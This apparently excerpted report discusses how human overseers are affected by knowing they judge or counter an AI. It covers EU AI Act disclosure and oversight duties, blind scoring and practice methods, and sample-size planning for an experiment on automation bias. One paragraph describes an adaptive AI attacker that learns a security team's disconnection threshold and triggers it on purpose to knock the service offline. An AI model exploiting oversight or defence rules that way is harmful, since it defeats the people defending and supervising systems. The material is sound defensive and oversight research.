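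Organisations can delay disclosure, so that an adjudicator judges an output first and learns afterwards who or what produced it. Delay is less useful for someone countering an AI, who may already have lost by the time they learn what they are facing. They should probably know from the start that it is an AI, and as much as possible about the particular system.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on disclosure and oversight, and so far only the disclosure rule applies. Article 50 requires providers, the organisations that put AI systems on the market under their own name, to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this covers professionals as well as consumers, but only when the AI itself communicates with a person in a genuine two-way exchange. Providers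 must give the notice at the start of the first interaction. They can omit it if the AI's identity would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the Commission wants them to interpret this exception narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Someone who only reads a written debate between AI systems probably isn't interacting with them in this sense, so the rule seems to allow a blind first reading. An adjudicator who can question the debaters would have to know that they are AIs, but wouldn't have to know which model argued for which answer.

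Article 14 covers the oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as many of those used in law enforcement and border control. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers have to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
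- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

These duties make it hard to hide from overseers that a high-risk system is an AI, since overseers have to understand its limitations. They could still judge some outputs before learning which came from the system. For systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

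An organisation that uses a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

These oversight rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them would have taken effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the sections of the Act containing Articles 14 and 26. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

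| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems listed by use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even when the rules apply, Article 14 will require providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to reduce it. In the experiment with cell samples, warning people about AI errors had only a modest effect at first. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the overseer's working conditions. It also argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The Omnibus also weakened a related duty on training. Organisations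 previously had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but they now have to support staff in developing that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Much work on countering AI falls outside the Act. It doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would exclude most air combat trials. Research and testing before a system reaches the market are also exempt, although tests in real-world conditions are not.

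### Practical options

Overseers and their organisations have several ways to limit any harm from knowing that they are dealing with an AI. Researchers have tested parts of most of these methods, but seldom on overseers.

| Option | What researchers have tested | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring an output blind, before learning its source | Deciding before seeing an AI's advice reduces over-reliance | Hiding the source makes overseers more accurate |
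| Reading arguments for both answers | This helps when the AI is wrong, with no clear gain overall | It helps professional overseers |
| Describing specific strengths and weaknesses | The wording of a description changes behaviour | A specific description improves overseers' decisions |
| Practising against the system | Game players learn to exploit some programs | Overseers learn to counter current AI systems |
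| Setting fixed rules for conceding or escalating | Nothing directly | Rules prevent early surrender and runaway escalation |

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the evidence for deciding before consulting an AI, which comes from earlier research on people. People who decide first can still be swayed by bad advice. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, everyone answered before consulting the model, yet the probability they gave to its answer rose from about 53% to 81%.

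Blind scoring also hides who produced the work being judged. The adjudicator records a score and reasons, learns the source, and can then add a second score without erasing the first. Keeping the first score matters because people may change their minds for poor reasons. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites research in which people thought less of art when they learned, after a first impression, that an AI had made it. With factual claims, a lower second score could be justified if the adjudicator now knows to check for a particular kind of error. An organisation that later finds out which claims were true can compare the two sets of scores to see whether knowing the source made the scores more accurate.

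Recchia and colleagues also had half of their participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. These participants moved less towards the model's own answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Overall, they were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. The probabilities they gave were less accurate overall, so the extra arguments may have confused some people when the model was right.

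A description of an AI system should give people information they can use. The auction bidders who read that an AI was "trained to play optimally" learned nothing about how to beat it and were less likely to raise while ahead, which was the only way to win a round against these agents. If the description had told them this, they could have planned for it. For an adjudicator, a useful description might give the system's error rate on each type of question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy for automation bias, but none of the experiments covered here tested such a description on overseers. The description would also need updating with each new version, or people could prepare for weaknesses the system no longer has, as Kasparov did against Deep Blue.

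Practice with a particular AI should teach overseers things that a description of it leaves out. Jeffery Xiong got better against Leela with practice, but players who improve this way are also the ones who choose to keep playing, so their results may not be typical. General experience with AI is not a good substitute. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, author labels still influenced participants who were familiar with AI and used it often.

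Practice can also do harm if the system rarely fails. If it is wrong once in 100 cases, an overseer who practises on 100 ordinary cases will see about one mistake and may learn mainly to trust it. The mammogram researchers began with only correct suggestions to build this kind of trust. Trainers can add known errors to the practice cases, but they should tell overseers how common errors are in normal use. Otherwise overseers may become too suspicious and reject good output.

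Fixed rules are the least tested option. They could help because each step in a contest can look reasonable even when the whole sequence isn't. A bidder who sets a limit of 60 points beforehand and keeps to it can't end up bidding 200 for a prize worth 100. A security team could decide to disconnect a server after a certain number of suspicious logins, without waiting to understand the attack. It could also require a second person to check before anyone concedes. Other people found Kasparov's missed draw within hours, so such a check can help, although a real attack may not leave enough time for one.

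An AI attacker that adapts may also learn the team's rule for disconnecting a server. It could then trigger the rule on purpose and shut the service down without breaking in. The team would then need to keep the exact threshold secret or change it from time to time.

### An experiment on overseers

A crossed experiment could show whether an AI label changes overseers' decisions. Suppose a human analyst and an AI system have each classified a large set of security alerts as harmless or dangerous, and the right answers are known. On many alerts, both will have given the same verdict. A researcher can truthfully present such a verdict as the analyst's or as the AI's, so the label can change without deception and without any change in the advice. The experiment would then run as follows:

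1. Each overseer classifies an alert alone.
2. The overseer sees the verdict with one of three descriptions, chosen at random for each person: "a human analyst", "an AI system", or "an AI system" with its record of strengths and weaknesses.
3. The overseer gives a final answer, and the researcher counts wrong verdicts accepted and right verdicts rejected.

Comparing the first two descriptions measures the label effect, and the third shows whether a more specific description helps. To measure the opponent effect, the same people could judge alerts on which the analyst and the AI disagreed. They would read only that each verdict was equally likely to come from the analyst or the AI, and half of them would see the AI's verdicts. This second part matters because alerts that both the analyst and the AI misjudge leave out mistakes that only an AI would make.

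Randomly assigning descriptions to individuals would avoid a weakness of the auction experiment, in which Ferraz and Houf assigned them by session. The alerts should include enough wrong verdicts to measure both kinds of error, although wrong verdicts would then be more common than in most real work.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. *Power* is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people per group is approximately

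n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Smallest detectable effect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | about 1,090 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.5 | about 63 |
| 1.1 | about 13 |

With three descriptions, detecting an effect of 0.2 between any two would take about 1,180 people. If accuracy varied between overseers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.2 would be a difference of two points, such as 70% compared with 68%, and an effect of 1.1 would be a fall from 70% to 59%. An air combat trial with 12 pilots in each group could easily miss an effect of the label that made a serious difference to the pilots' decisions.

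Recchia and colleagues calculated that 192 people would give them 85% power to detect an effect of 0.2. They needed fewer people mainly because they compared one group with a fixed figure, the model's own 75% accuracy, whereas a comparison between two groups has to allow for chance variation in both.

Few organisations have hundreds of trained overseers, but researchers can reduce the number they need by testing each person on more alerts. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. With 40 alerts each, luck raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 10 points, so a two-point label effect is 0.2 standard deviations. With 160 alerts each, luck matters less, so the standard deviation is about 8 points and the same effect is about 0.25 standard deviations. Detecting it then takes about 240 people per group instead of 390.

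Each overseer could also judge some alerts under the human label and others under the AI label. If people's accuracy under the two labels correlated at 0.8, about 80 people in total would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2. But the overseers would notice the labels changing and might guess the purpose of the experiment.

Testing whether professionals react differently from the general public would take many more participants. Detecting a difference of 0.2 in the label effect between the two groups would take about 3,100 people, half of them professionals. A more realistic plan would be to measure the effect in a large public sample, then use a smaller sample of professionals to check for a much larger effect.

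An experiment on countering an AI opponent would need a different measure, because once the opponent starts reacting, the effect of being told it is an AI soon mixes with the effect of how it behaves. Researchers could give every security team the same scripted attack, which would run the same way whatever the team did. Or they could use a live opponent and compare only the teams' first decisions, before the opponent had responded. First decisions wouldn't show whether people give up too early, so the scripted attack is the better test of that, provided it lasts long enough for a team to become discouraged.
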